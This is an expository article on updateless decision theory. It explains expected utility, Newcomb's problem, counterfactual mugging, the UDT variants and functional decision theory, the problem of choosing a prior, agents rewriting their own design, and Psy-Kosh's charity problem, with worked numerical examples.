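# Updatelessness in decision theory, and whether it means ignoring one's own utility

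## Beliefs, values and the rule that combines them

Updatelessness is a property of certain rules of choice in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An updateless agent picks the whole plan that looked best before it observed anything and keeps to it afterwards. Sometimes the plan requires a payment that the agent knows, by the time it is due, will bring nothing back. The best-known example is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

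Suppose a woman hands $100 to a stranger, knowing that she will get no money, thanks or better reputation in return. She may be selfless, or she may be following an unusual decision rule. The payment would look like a gift in either case, and an observer couldn't tell which explanation is right from the act alone, because different combinations of beliefs, values and decision rule can lead to the same act.

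Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, separates those three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into a utility function, which assigns a number to every consequence, a probability function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible event, and a norm for combining the two. Any of the three could explain why the woman pays the $100. Her beliefs would explain it if she secretly expected a reward, but the story rules that out. Perhaps she values a dollar in the stranger's pocket as much as $1.20 in her own. Then the payment scores −100 + 120 = 20 for her, and she should pay under the ordinary rule of choice. If she instead places no value on the stranger's dollars, the payment scores −100, and if she still makes it on purpose, her rule of choice must differ from the ordinary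 one.

### What "utility" measures

The word "utility" is misleading here. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used it for pleasure or happiness, and in everyday speech it still suggests a benefit to somebody. Most decision theorists now use it to describe preferences, so saying that one outcome has more utility for an agent than another just means that the agent prefers it. These preferences need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a parent who would rather die than let a child die. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed in 1977 that describing a person's psychology requires three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy, such as pain at watching others suffer, and one for commitments that may conflict even with this broader self-interest.

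A miser and a saint can both maximise their own utility. Both can be rational under decision theory in its usual form, which requires only a minimal sort of rationality and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* puts it, sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. An agent that "ignored its own utility" in the technical sense would have no basis for choosing, but it could ignore its own welfare, which may or may not figure in its utility function.

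An agent's choice depends on how much it wants each outcome relative to the others, as well as on the order in which it ranks them. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely must decide whether to take an umbrella. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

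### A bet, before and after a hint

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of the probability of the outcome given the act times the utility of the outcome:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Suppose a bet on one roll of a fair die costs $4 and pays $10 if the number is even, so the bettor ends up either $6 ahead or $4 behind. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the expected utility of accepting is ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, and that of refusing is 0, so the bettor should accept. The same holds for someone who plans to give the winnings to charity, provided that they value a dollar for the charity as much as a dollar of their own.

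Now someone honest looks at the die and reports that the number is 3 or lower. The bettor's original probabilities are called the prior. To condition on the report, the bettor sets the probability of each number it excludes to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes. The probabilities of 4, 5 and 6 fall to zero, and those of 1, 2 and 3 rise from a sixth to a third each. Only one of the three remaining numbers is even, so accepting is now worth ⅓ × 6 − ⅔ × 4, a loss of about 67 cents, and the bettor should refuse. If the report had been "4 or higher", accepting would have been worth about $2.67. An agent that replaces its prior in this way and then chooses by the new probabilities is updating.

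There is another way to reach the same behaviour. Instead of waiting for the report and then choosing an act, the bettor can sit down beforehand and choose a policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a map from observations to actions, so it fixes in advance what the agent does on hearing either report. With two possible reports and two possible acts there are four policies, and the prior alone is enough to rate them:

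| Policy | Expected gain under the prior |
|---|---|
| Accept on either report | $1.00 |
| Accept only on "4 or higher" | $1.33 |
| Accept only on "3 or lower" | −$0.33 |
| Refuse on either report | $0.00 |

The best policy prescribes exactly what the updating bettor does, and this would hold with other numbers too. A policy's value under the prior is a sum with one term for each report. Each term is the probability of that report times the expected utility of the prescribed act given that report. The updating bettor maximizes each term, and therefore the sum.

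The argument assumes that what the agent would do on hearing one report makes no difference to what happens after the other. This is true of a die, which does not respond to anyone's plans, but someone who can predict the agent might respond to them, and then the parts of the sum are no longer independent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing by policy and choosing after conditioning often agree, and that where they differ the policy chooser has the advantage, since it can always imitate an agent that conditions and the reverse does not hold. The policy chooser's advantage is in its average result across the possible observations. Whether that should matter to an agent that already knows which observation it has made is contested.

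### Newcomb's problem

A predictor complicates a decision even when the agent has nothing to observe. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. Nobody can change the contents now.

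| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what one should expect given that one does it. The agent's choice is evidence about the forecast, so the probability that the opaque box is full depends on which act is being rated. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates the expected values for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, as it does whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

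Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes. Taking one box cannot cause a million dollars to have been there since morning, so CDT uses the same probability, x, that the box is full for both choices. One box is worth x × 1,000,000 and both boxes are worth x × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever x is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, since leaving the $1,000 behind is a good sign but does not cause the box to be full.

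The chief argument for taking one box is that one-boxers mostly leave with a million dollars and two-boxers mostly with a thousand. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person who misses the million has made no mistake in choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) object in *Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor pays based on which act it forecasts, regardless of how the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick, finds no consensus and sides with CDT. He makes an exception of sorts for a predictor so accurate that it must fully simulate the chooser's thoughts. A chooser who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, since the simulated choice determines whether the predictor fills it.

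Newcomb's problem is relevant to the woman with the $100 because it separates the decision rule from beliefs and values. The evidential and causal agents can have the same beliefs about the set-up and the same utility function, here money for oneself, and differ only in their rule. The evidential agent leaves behind $1,000 that it can see, and an onlooker who didn't know about the predictor might well think it doesn't care about money.

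### When two decisions are correlated

Two decisions are correlated in the sense that matters for Newcomb's problem when they come out alike because the same reasoning produces them. This is narrower than correlation in ordinary statistics, which can have any source. The deciders may be two people, or an agent and a predictor who has a good model of how the agent thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be nearly certain that the second shows the same number, because both are doing the same calculation.

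Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the smoking lesion, an imaginary disease that gives people a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, lung cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. An agent following the usual form of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while an agent following CDT smokes. Like the predictor, the lesion determines beforehand whether the agent gets the big prize, but it doesn't model anyone's reasoning. If a CDT agent could make a binding commitment in advance, she would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor makes its forecast, since that would cause the forecast to be favourable, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

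Even a very accurate forecast may involve no correlation that an agent can use. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a game-show oracle who is right 99% of the time asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. If she also knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and her choice then tells her nothing more about it. Even EDT then gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. EDT would give her a reason only if her choice were still evidence about the box after she had taken account of everything else she knows.

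In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) showed that another prisoner's decision can take the place of the prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. If the two think alike, each one's choice is evidence of the other's. The likeness need not be close for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. They do so once the estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That threshold is again 50.05% here. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the prisoners are.

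Someone who declines the thousand in this game gives another person a million dollars, but not necessarily out of generosity. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents and note in a footnote that the agent who cooperates does not care about its opponent's utility. It reasons that both will act alike, compares the two outcomes in which they do, and picks the one that gives it more utility. A defender of CDT will say that this agent reasons badly, but need not attribute its choice to kindness.

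### Two readings of "ignoring one's own utility"

Someone might describe an agent that pays and gets nothing in return as ignoring its own utility and, if the agent seems calculating, as doing so out of self-interest. This description could mean either of two things.

Ignoring one's own utility could mean giving one's own welfare no weight. That would be a fact about the agent's utility function and would leave its decision rule open, since an agent can pursue other people's good using causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or another rule. The phrase "self-regarding grounds" fits this reading awkwardly, because the agent could have had such grounds only if it adopted the outlook while it still cared about itself and expected to benefit from the change.

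It could also mean that the agent cares about its own welfare as much as anyone does, but forgoes a gain because it benefits from being disposed to do so. The usual example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who gets a lift only if the driver foresees that she will pay once she is safe. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, and even a causal decision theorist can accept part of this reasoning there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conciliatory position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although actually taking one box remains irrational. Others hold that if the disposition is rational, so is acting on it. This reading therefore leaves open whether the benefit of a disposition can justify an act that, considered by itself, only leaves the agent worse off.

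An agent that pays for the stranger's sake and one that pays because the disposition to pay earns something would behave differently in some cases. If the stranger is going to burn the $100, the first agent has no reason to pay, but the second still does, as long as someone was in a position to reward the disposition. If instead nobody could have known or guessed what the agent would do, and the stranger really needs the money, the first agent pays and the second keeps its $100. An updateless agent has to be checked against both descriptions, which requires knowing what its utility function contains and which probabilities it uses to calculate what a disposition is worth.

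## What "updateless" means

The best-known updateless rule is updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it out in symbols. In its corrected form, the agent works out the following sum for every policy f that it might follow:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), over all histories E

It picks the policy with the highest total, f*. When it observes x, it does f*(x), the act that f* prescribes for x.

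An observation x covers everything the agent remembers and perceives when it chooses. A history E is a complete account of how things might go. Dai treats a universe as a computer program that contains the agent's reasoning. The agent may not know which program it lives in, so each E is strictly a list of histories, one for each program. M(f, E) is the probability that E would come about if the agent followed policy f, and these probabilities add up to 1 for each policy. U(E) is the utility of E.

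In the earlier bet on a die, suppose the bettor's policy is to accept only if the report is "4 or higher". M gives a probability of one sixth to the history in which the die shows 2, the report is "3 or lower" and the bettor refuses. It gives zero to every history in which the bettor hears "3 or lower" and accepts, because the policy is to refuse on that report. The sum doesn't depend on which report the bettor actually hears. "Updateless" means that the agent's observations don't change the probabilities it uses to rate its policies.

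Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition", and neither he nor McAllister explains how it produces its numbers. This is a large gap. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the choice of policy depends almost entirely on how likely the opaque box is to be full under each one. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem and assumes that the agent has some way of forming beliefs under it.

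The rule doesn't determine U. In Dai's proposal, a designer writes the preferences into the agent before it runs, and they may concern the agent's own bank balance, a stranger's health or the number of trees in Norway. An agent that cares only about itself can follow the rule as well as an impartial one. Dai also allows preferences about how possible universes relate to each other, such as a preference that two of them turn out alike. If what the agent wants in one universe doesn't depend on what happens in another, its preferences reduce to a probability for each universe and a utility for what happens there.

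### Counterfactual mugging

The woman who hands over $100 knowing she will get nothing back could be following this rule. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on tails, and if so gives the agent $10,000. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

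Nesov rules out the obvious ways the agent might still gain by paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, and the payment will change nothing else. The coin is also deterministic, so the agent can't reason that half of all parallel worlds contain a version of it collecting the $10,000.

| Policy | Coin falls tails | Coin falls heads | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
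| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent that wants only money for itself therefore pays. An updating agent has already lowered the probability of heads to zero when it chooses, so it compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. CDT and EDT, in their usual forms, both update and refuse. EDT takes correlation into account, but this doesn't change its choice. Paying is excellent evidence of what Omega would have done on heads, but the agent knows that heads didn't happen.

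*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, points out that before the toss, both kinds of updating agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Nesov mentions that an agent could make such an agreement binding by signing a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. An agent that learns of the game only after the toss has no chance to sign one.

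Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. Dai writes the game as a short computer program that calls a prediction routine, and says only that the routine must be accurate enough. If the prediction is right with probability q, a policy of paying costs $50 on average and brings in ½ × 10,000 × (2q − 1) dollars more than refusing. Paying is therefore better when q is above 50.5%.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarian welfare maximisation applied to one's possible selves. The comparison fits how the agent weighs worlds, since it accepts a loss in the tails world for a larger gain in the heads world, but it doesn't extend to other people. The agent gives no weight to Omega's $100 gain unless U includes it.

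### When updating leads to the same choice

The updating bettor and the policy chooser agreed about the die, and the reason can be stated generally. Suppose that the agent makes exactly one observation, x(w), in each possible world w. Suppose also that its policy can't alter the prior probability P(w) of any world, and that its payoff u in each world depends only on the world and on the act it takes there. Then the value of a policy is

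EU(f) = Σ P(w) × u(w, f(x(w))), over all worlds w

Collecting the worlds in which the agent observes the same thing gives

EU(f) = Σ P(x) × [ Σ P(w given x) × u(w, f(x)) ]

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over the worlds that fit each observation. The expression in square brackets is the one that an updating agent maximises after observing x, and it contains no part of the policy except the answer to x. As with the die, choosing the best act for each observation therefore maximises the whole sum. The policy may prescribe anything for observations with a prior probability of zero.

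Dai uses an example to show that an updateless agent reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning in such cases. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions that gives the best average score over all possible orders of the balls, and it never updates explicitly. The best function is the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left. The agent's prediction starts at 1/2, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, and to 3/8 if the second is red too, as it would if the agent updated after every draw.

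### Payoffs that depend on what one would do elsewhere

In counterfactual mugging, the payoff in the heads world depends on what the agent would do in the tails world. The policy's answer to Omega's request therefore affects both terms of the expected utility sum. An updating agent considers only the tails term, where refusing gives the higher payoff, and leaves out the heads term, which includes the $10,000.

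Demski and colleagues give a test for when this can happen. They divide the expected utility of a policy into branches, one for each possible observation. An act in one branch gives the agent no reason to depart from updating if it has a negligible effect on how likely the branches are and on how well the agent does in the others. In their summary, UDT "behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to."

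A symmetric version of the mugging shows that this kind of dependence doesn't always defeat an updating agent. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent with a policy of paying gains $9,900 either way, and one with a policy of refusing gets nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying on heads doesn't cause the agent to be someone who would have paid on tails. An EDT agent can pay even after updating, if it treats its choice on heads as evidence of what it would have chosen on tails. The prize is in a world the agent still considers possible, whereas in Nesov's version the only prize is in a world the agent has ruled out, so updating changes what EDT recommends there.

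### Worlds with several deciders

The derivation also assumed that there is one decider in each world. Dai had been thinking about worlds with several deciders before he proposed UDT, and *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, a collection of his old mailing-list messages, includes an example from 2007. A mad scientist has scanned a prisoner's brain and runs the mind on a computer. He rolls a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and if it lands on 0 he makes 90 more copies of the mind. Every copy has to guess whether the die shows 0. The copies are identical and run deterministically, so they all give the same answer. If it is right, the scientist will support the prisoner's family.

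Of the 100 deciders across the ten equally likely results, 91 are in the case where the die shows 0. If the prisoner thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it should be 91% sure that the die shows 0. An agent that simply acts on this figure answers "yes", which gets the family support on one roll in ten, while a policy of answering "no" gets them support on nine in ten. Dai would answer "no" because he cares here about whether the family gets support, and the number of copies makes no difference to that.

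Psy-Kosh's problem creates the same conflict with ordinary people in separate rooms and no copying. It therefore avoids a possible objection to the 91% figure, which is that copying a mind is a peculiar way of producing evidence.

### What an updateless agent learns

An updateless agent can still respond to observations, and a good policy usually does so a great deal. Dai's agent, for example, changes its prediction after every ball. The name suggests an agent that ignores what happens around it, and some readers of Nesov's post took it that way. One of them wrote that the essence of UDT was to set a policy now and never update it. Another reader replied that a fixed policy doesn't prevent the agent from doing different things in different circumstances.

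The agent can also hold updated beliefs. When Omega asks for the $100, the agent may be certain that the coin fell tails, say so if asked, and bet on it. Suppose a bystander then offers it a $1 ticket that pays $2 if the coin fell tails. Under the prior, the policy "buy the ticket if you have seen tails" gains $1 half the time and never loses, so it is worth 50 cents and the agent should buy. The same agent then gives Omega $100, with its belief about the coin unchanged. Its policy for the bystander's offer doesn't affect what happens if the coin falls heads, so the best policy there agrees with the updated belief, but its policy for Omega's request does affect what happens in that case.

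Informal accounts can blur the difference between how an agent rates its policies and what it knows. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, tells readers that they can act as if there were no fact of the matter about which day it is when they wake up. This describes how the agent rates its policies, and it need not mean that the agent doesn't know the date.

A variant of the mugging by Demski and colleagues shows how finely the rule can separate the two. They lower the stakes to $10 and $100, and Omega now asks for money on heads. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent watches Omega toss it repeatedly before the toss that counts.

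In one version, Omega decides whether to give the agent the $100 by considering what the agent would have done after seeing these same demonstration tosses. The agent should then use the tosses to estimate the probability of heads, h. Paying costs $10 with probability h and earns $100 with probability 1 − h, so paying is worthwhile if h is below 10/11.

In the other version, Omega considers every series of demonstration tosses that the agent might have seen and pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Each series then adds to the expected cost and the expected reward in the same one-to-ten ratio, so the agent should pay whichever series it saw. The agent therefore uses the demonstration tosses only when Omega's own reasoning takes them as given.

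### From single acts to whole policies

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, and Dai published his proposal on 13 August, without yet calling it "updateless decision theory". Dai wrote that he saw little hope of Eliezer Yudkowsky publishing timeless decision theory soon, so he had put together an alternative from ideas under discussion on LessWrong. According to a comment on Nesov's post, Joshua Von Korff came up with counterfactual mugging independently.

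Academic philosophers were debating a similar problem. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described agents who follow standard decision theory one choice at a time and end in disaster, which they could escape if they could bind themselves in advance. They held that this does not count against the theory. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham argued that their defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it.

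Dai's original rule, now known as UDT1, was already updateless, but it evaluated individual acts. McAllister writes its probabilities as M(x, y, E), the probability that E would come about if the agent were to do y on observing x. This differs from the probability of E given that the agent has observed x. Histories in which the agent observes something else stay in the sum, which is why UDT1 recommends paying Omega.

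Dai noticed in 2010 that this was not enough. In his example, Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 considers choosing A and has to judge what copy 2 would then do. If it assumes copy 2 would choose the same, both options are worth nothing. If it assumes copy 2 would choose the opposite, A and B are equally good, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

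UDT1.1 corrects this by choosing a whole policy before looking at the number. Two of the four possible policies win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they follow the same winning policy and collect the money.

A single agent can also fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told it is now on its second try, and chooses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. A UDT1 agent that expects its other self to press red will press red too, since a likely $5 is better than a likely nothing. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times. If the agent couldn't tell the two occasions apart, a single answer would settle both choices, and even UDT1 would pick green.

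UDT1.1 also has problems, some of which involve thinking time. In *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, Dai describes two UDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma, one of which can compute for vastly longer. That agent is likely to simulate its opponent by accident while working out the consequences of its options, see what the opponent does and then defect. In 2011 Dai responded with UDT2, in which an agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before it does so. He has since said that he isn't very happy with it.

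Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, is closely related to UDT. It rates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision function output that act wherever the function is computed, whether in the agent's head or in a predictor's model of the agent. FDT treats the agent's observation as an input to the function and doesn't use it to exclude worlds in which the agent observes something else. As usually formulated, FDT rates single acts, as UDT1 does, but unlike Dai's theory it relies on causal diagrams. Stuart Armstrong regards *Anthropic Decision Theory*, his treatment of problems with several copies of an agent, as a special case of UDT and FDT.

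One objection to FDT probably applies to UDT too. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, FDT recommends leaving $1,000 behind even though the agent can see the million in the other box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it is still rational to take both, even though people who do so usually leave with less. He traces the disagreement to the idea that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Someone who doesn't accept that standard has little reason to be persuaded by the $4,950.

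### Which prior?

The definition doesn't specify which prior the agent should use, and the agent's behaviour can depend entirely on that choice. The agent refuses to pay Omega if it fixes its prior after learning that the coin fell tails, but pays if it fixed its prior the day before. In effect, an agent has updated on everything it learned before its prior was fixed. A commenter on Nesov's post asked, "why are you using your old prior instead of your current posterior?" Supporters answer that the old prior gives better results on average, but they use the old prior to calculate that average.

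The possibilities in the prior also matter. Another commenter invented No-mega, a being just as reliable as Omega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent thinks beforehand that it will meet one of the two, and will meet No-mega with probability p, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p. At Nesov's stakes, paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't discard No-mega just because it has met Omega and has no evidence of any No-mega. It has to have given No-mega a low probability from the start. A prior can also leave out which person the agent is, which matters a good deal if the agent is selfish.

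The question is harder when the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent with unlimited computing power has always known the digit. If it is odd, paying loses $100 in every history the agent considers possible, so refusing is the better policy. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might give odd and even a probability of one half each, and then paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. But suppose this agent calculates the digit before Omega asks for the money. To be updateless about mathematical facts too, it must still use the probabilities it had before the calculation.

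Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on this problem, sees a fundamental trade-off in it. Learning the digit may help the agent in many situations that it can't foresee. But if it lets its choices depend on the digit, it gives up the advantage of having one policy for both possibilities. The same trade-off arises in the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and a clash is the worst result for both. A player who waits to see what the other does, and then responds sensibly, gives the other a reason to be aggressive. Even thinking hard about what the opponent will do can weaken a player's position in this way. It may therefore seem best to commit to aggression before thinking further, but if both players do that, they clash.

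The obvious reply is that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. This seems right but incomplete. Learning the digit doesn't by itself force an agent to refuse Omega, but Soto argues that the agent must still decide which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, the agent loses its strategic advantage, and otherwise it is back to relying on a prior that may be very poor. An agent could take many intermediate positions, updating on some kinds of information and not others, but no one has found a simple rule for choosing which.

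Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for one part of this problem, the case where the agent discovers a possibility it had never considered. The agent revises its prior to include the new possibility and chooses the policy that looks best under the revised prior, while remaining updateless about the possibilities it had already considered. It therefore doesn't have to keep to a plan it made without knowing about the new possibility. Soto thinks the trade-off remains, because the agent must still judge from its current knowledge which commitments are safe to make.

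Demski and colleagues work with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them through further computation. They acknowledge that the early probabilities can be almost anything, because the reasoner hasn't had time to think, so there is very little reason to choose a policy because it looked best under those probabilities. Demski and Soto devised a version of UDT for this setting, but Demski and colleagues concede that it was "not a very good one". They would like an agent that acts as though it had updated on its calculations whenever that is an advantage, as in the first version of the biased-coin game, but they don't yet know how to build one. Part of the difficulty is that it isn't clear what should count as an observation when all the agent has done is think.

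### Whether such an agent would keep its own design

An agent that expects to meet Omega and knows it will refuse to pay has a reason to change itself beforehand into an agent that pays. UDT seems to remove that reason, since a UDT agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this and knew of no earlier published proof. They ask when an agent that can rewrite its own responses to future observations would prefer to do so.

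UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy of self-modification if the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour in which the agent leaves its code alone and does what its modified self would have done. If the first policy has a robot alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the second has the robot only pretend to. In a fair world the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent might be indifferent between them. The fairness assumption is hard to avoid, because a world that penalised agents for leaving their own code alone would give any agent a reason to change it.

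The authors find this result unsatisfying. UDT1.1 chooses its entire policy in one calculation, so the agent has no later decisions to trust or distrust, and no real agent could rate all its policies at once. They would prefer a proof in which the agent trusts its future choices without being able to predict them. UDT1 suits that aim better because it takes one decision at a time, but it can fall into traps like the one with the red and green buttons, and an agent that foresaw such a trap would want to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent.

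One of their theorems for UDT1 therefore assumes that the agent faces no such traps, which is close to assuming that it has faith in its own decisions. Another requires the agent to know only that its future acts will come from the same rule, not what they will be, but its other assumptions are stronger. A single modification may change only one response, and the agent must be able to estimate how good its best future act will be before it knows which act that is. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

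In all the theorems, the standard for judging self-modification is the agent's own prior and utility function. That function can assign value to anything, so the theorems apply equally to selfish and generous agents. They also apply to an agent with a foolish prior, which will see no more reason to redesign itself than a well-informed agent would.

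## Counting the same evidence twice when decisions are correlated

Updating can cost a group money even when all its members want the same thing. The standard example comes from Psy-Kosh, a commenter on LessWrong. In its usual version, ten people who care about the same charity sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads he picks one of the ten at random to be a "decider", and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether they are a decider but nothing about the others. Each decider then answers "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation.

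| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could meet beforehand, they would agree on "nay", because it gives the charity $700 for certain, while "yea" gives it an expected ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550.

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. This is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so by ordinary updating she should be 90% sure of tails. She expects the other deciders to reason as she does and give the same answer. She calculates that "yea" is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which is more than $700, so she says "yea". Every other decider does the same, and the charity receives $550 on average instead of $700.

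Her 90% is correct. If all ten people guess the coin from what they have heard about themselves, nine of them guess right whichever way it fell. On tails, the one who guesses wrong is the only non-decider, so the mistake does no harm. But on heads that person is the sole decider. A misled person therefore controls the donation half the time, even though each decider is right to think she probably isn't the one misled.

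### Where the nine deciders come in twice

The error shows up if the $910 is taken apart. The average number of deciders is ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5. The probability of tails for someone who knows she is a decider is (½ × 9)/5, or 0.9, and that of heads is (½ × 1)/5, or 0.1. Written out in full, her sum is

910 = (½ × 9 × 1,000 + ½ × 1 × 100) / 5

She counts the $1,000 nine times, although the charity would receive it only once. The factor of nine comes from the probability, because tails gives her nine chances of being a decider. But she also credits her own answer with the whole $1,000, which she can do only by assuming that the other eight deciders answer as she does. She therefore counts the nine deciders twice, first to make tails more probable and then to make her one answer count for all of them.

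The same calculation would be right under different rules. Suppose the organiser paid separately for every decider, so that nine "yeas" on tails brought in $9,000 and nine "nays" $6,300. Then "yea" would be worth $4,550 on average and "nay" $3,500, so the ten would also agree on "yea" at their meeting. A reply in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, the discussion under Psy-Kosh's original comment, points out that the paradox would also vanish if the organiser asked one randomly selected person. If he donates only when that person is a decider, planning to say "yea" is worth ½ × 0.9 × 1,000 + ½ × 0.1 × 100 = $455, against $350 for "nay". Under this rule, having more deciders on tails makes a "yea" more likely to count there, so the calculation should include the update.

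A causal decision theorist avoids the double counting because she doesn't treat her answer as determining anyone else's. If she expects the others to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 to her and "nay" only 0.1 × 700 = $70, because on tails her "nay" would break unanimity and earn nothing. If she expects them to say "nay", "yea" is worth $10 and "nay" $700. She should therefore answer as she expects the others to. If she is sure they will all give the same answer but unsure which, she should say "yea" when she thinks they are more than about 45% likely to say "yea". Once a group of updating causal agents has settled on either answer, no member has a reason to switch.

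### Dividing the responsibility

One repair keeps the 90% probability of tails and the assumption that the deciders answer alike, but credits each decider with only her share of the donation. On tails she is one of nine deciders, so her share is a ninth. Under this rule, "yea" is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so she says "nay".

These are the original $550 and $700 divided by five. The number of deciders raises the probability of tails by some factor, and dividing the donation by that number cancels the factor. As long as everyone has the same chance of being a decider and all the deciders answer alike, the divided sums rank the plans in the same order as the meeting did.

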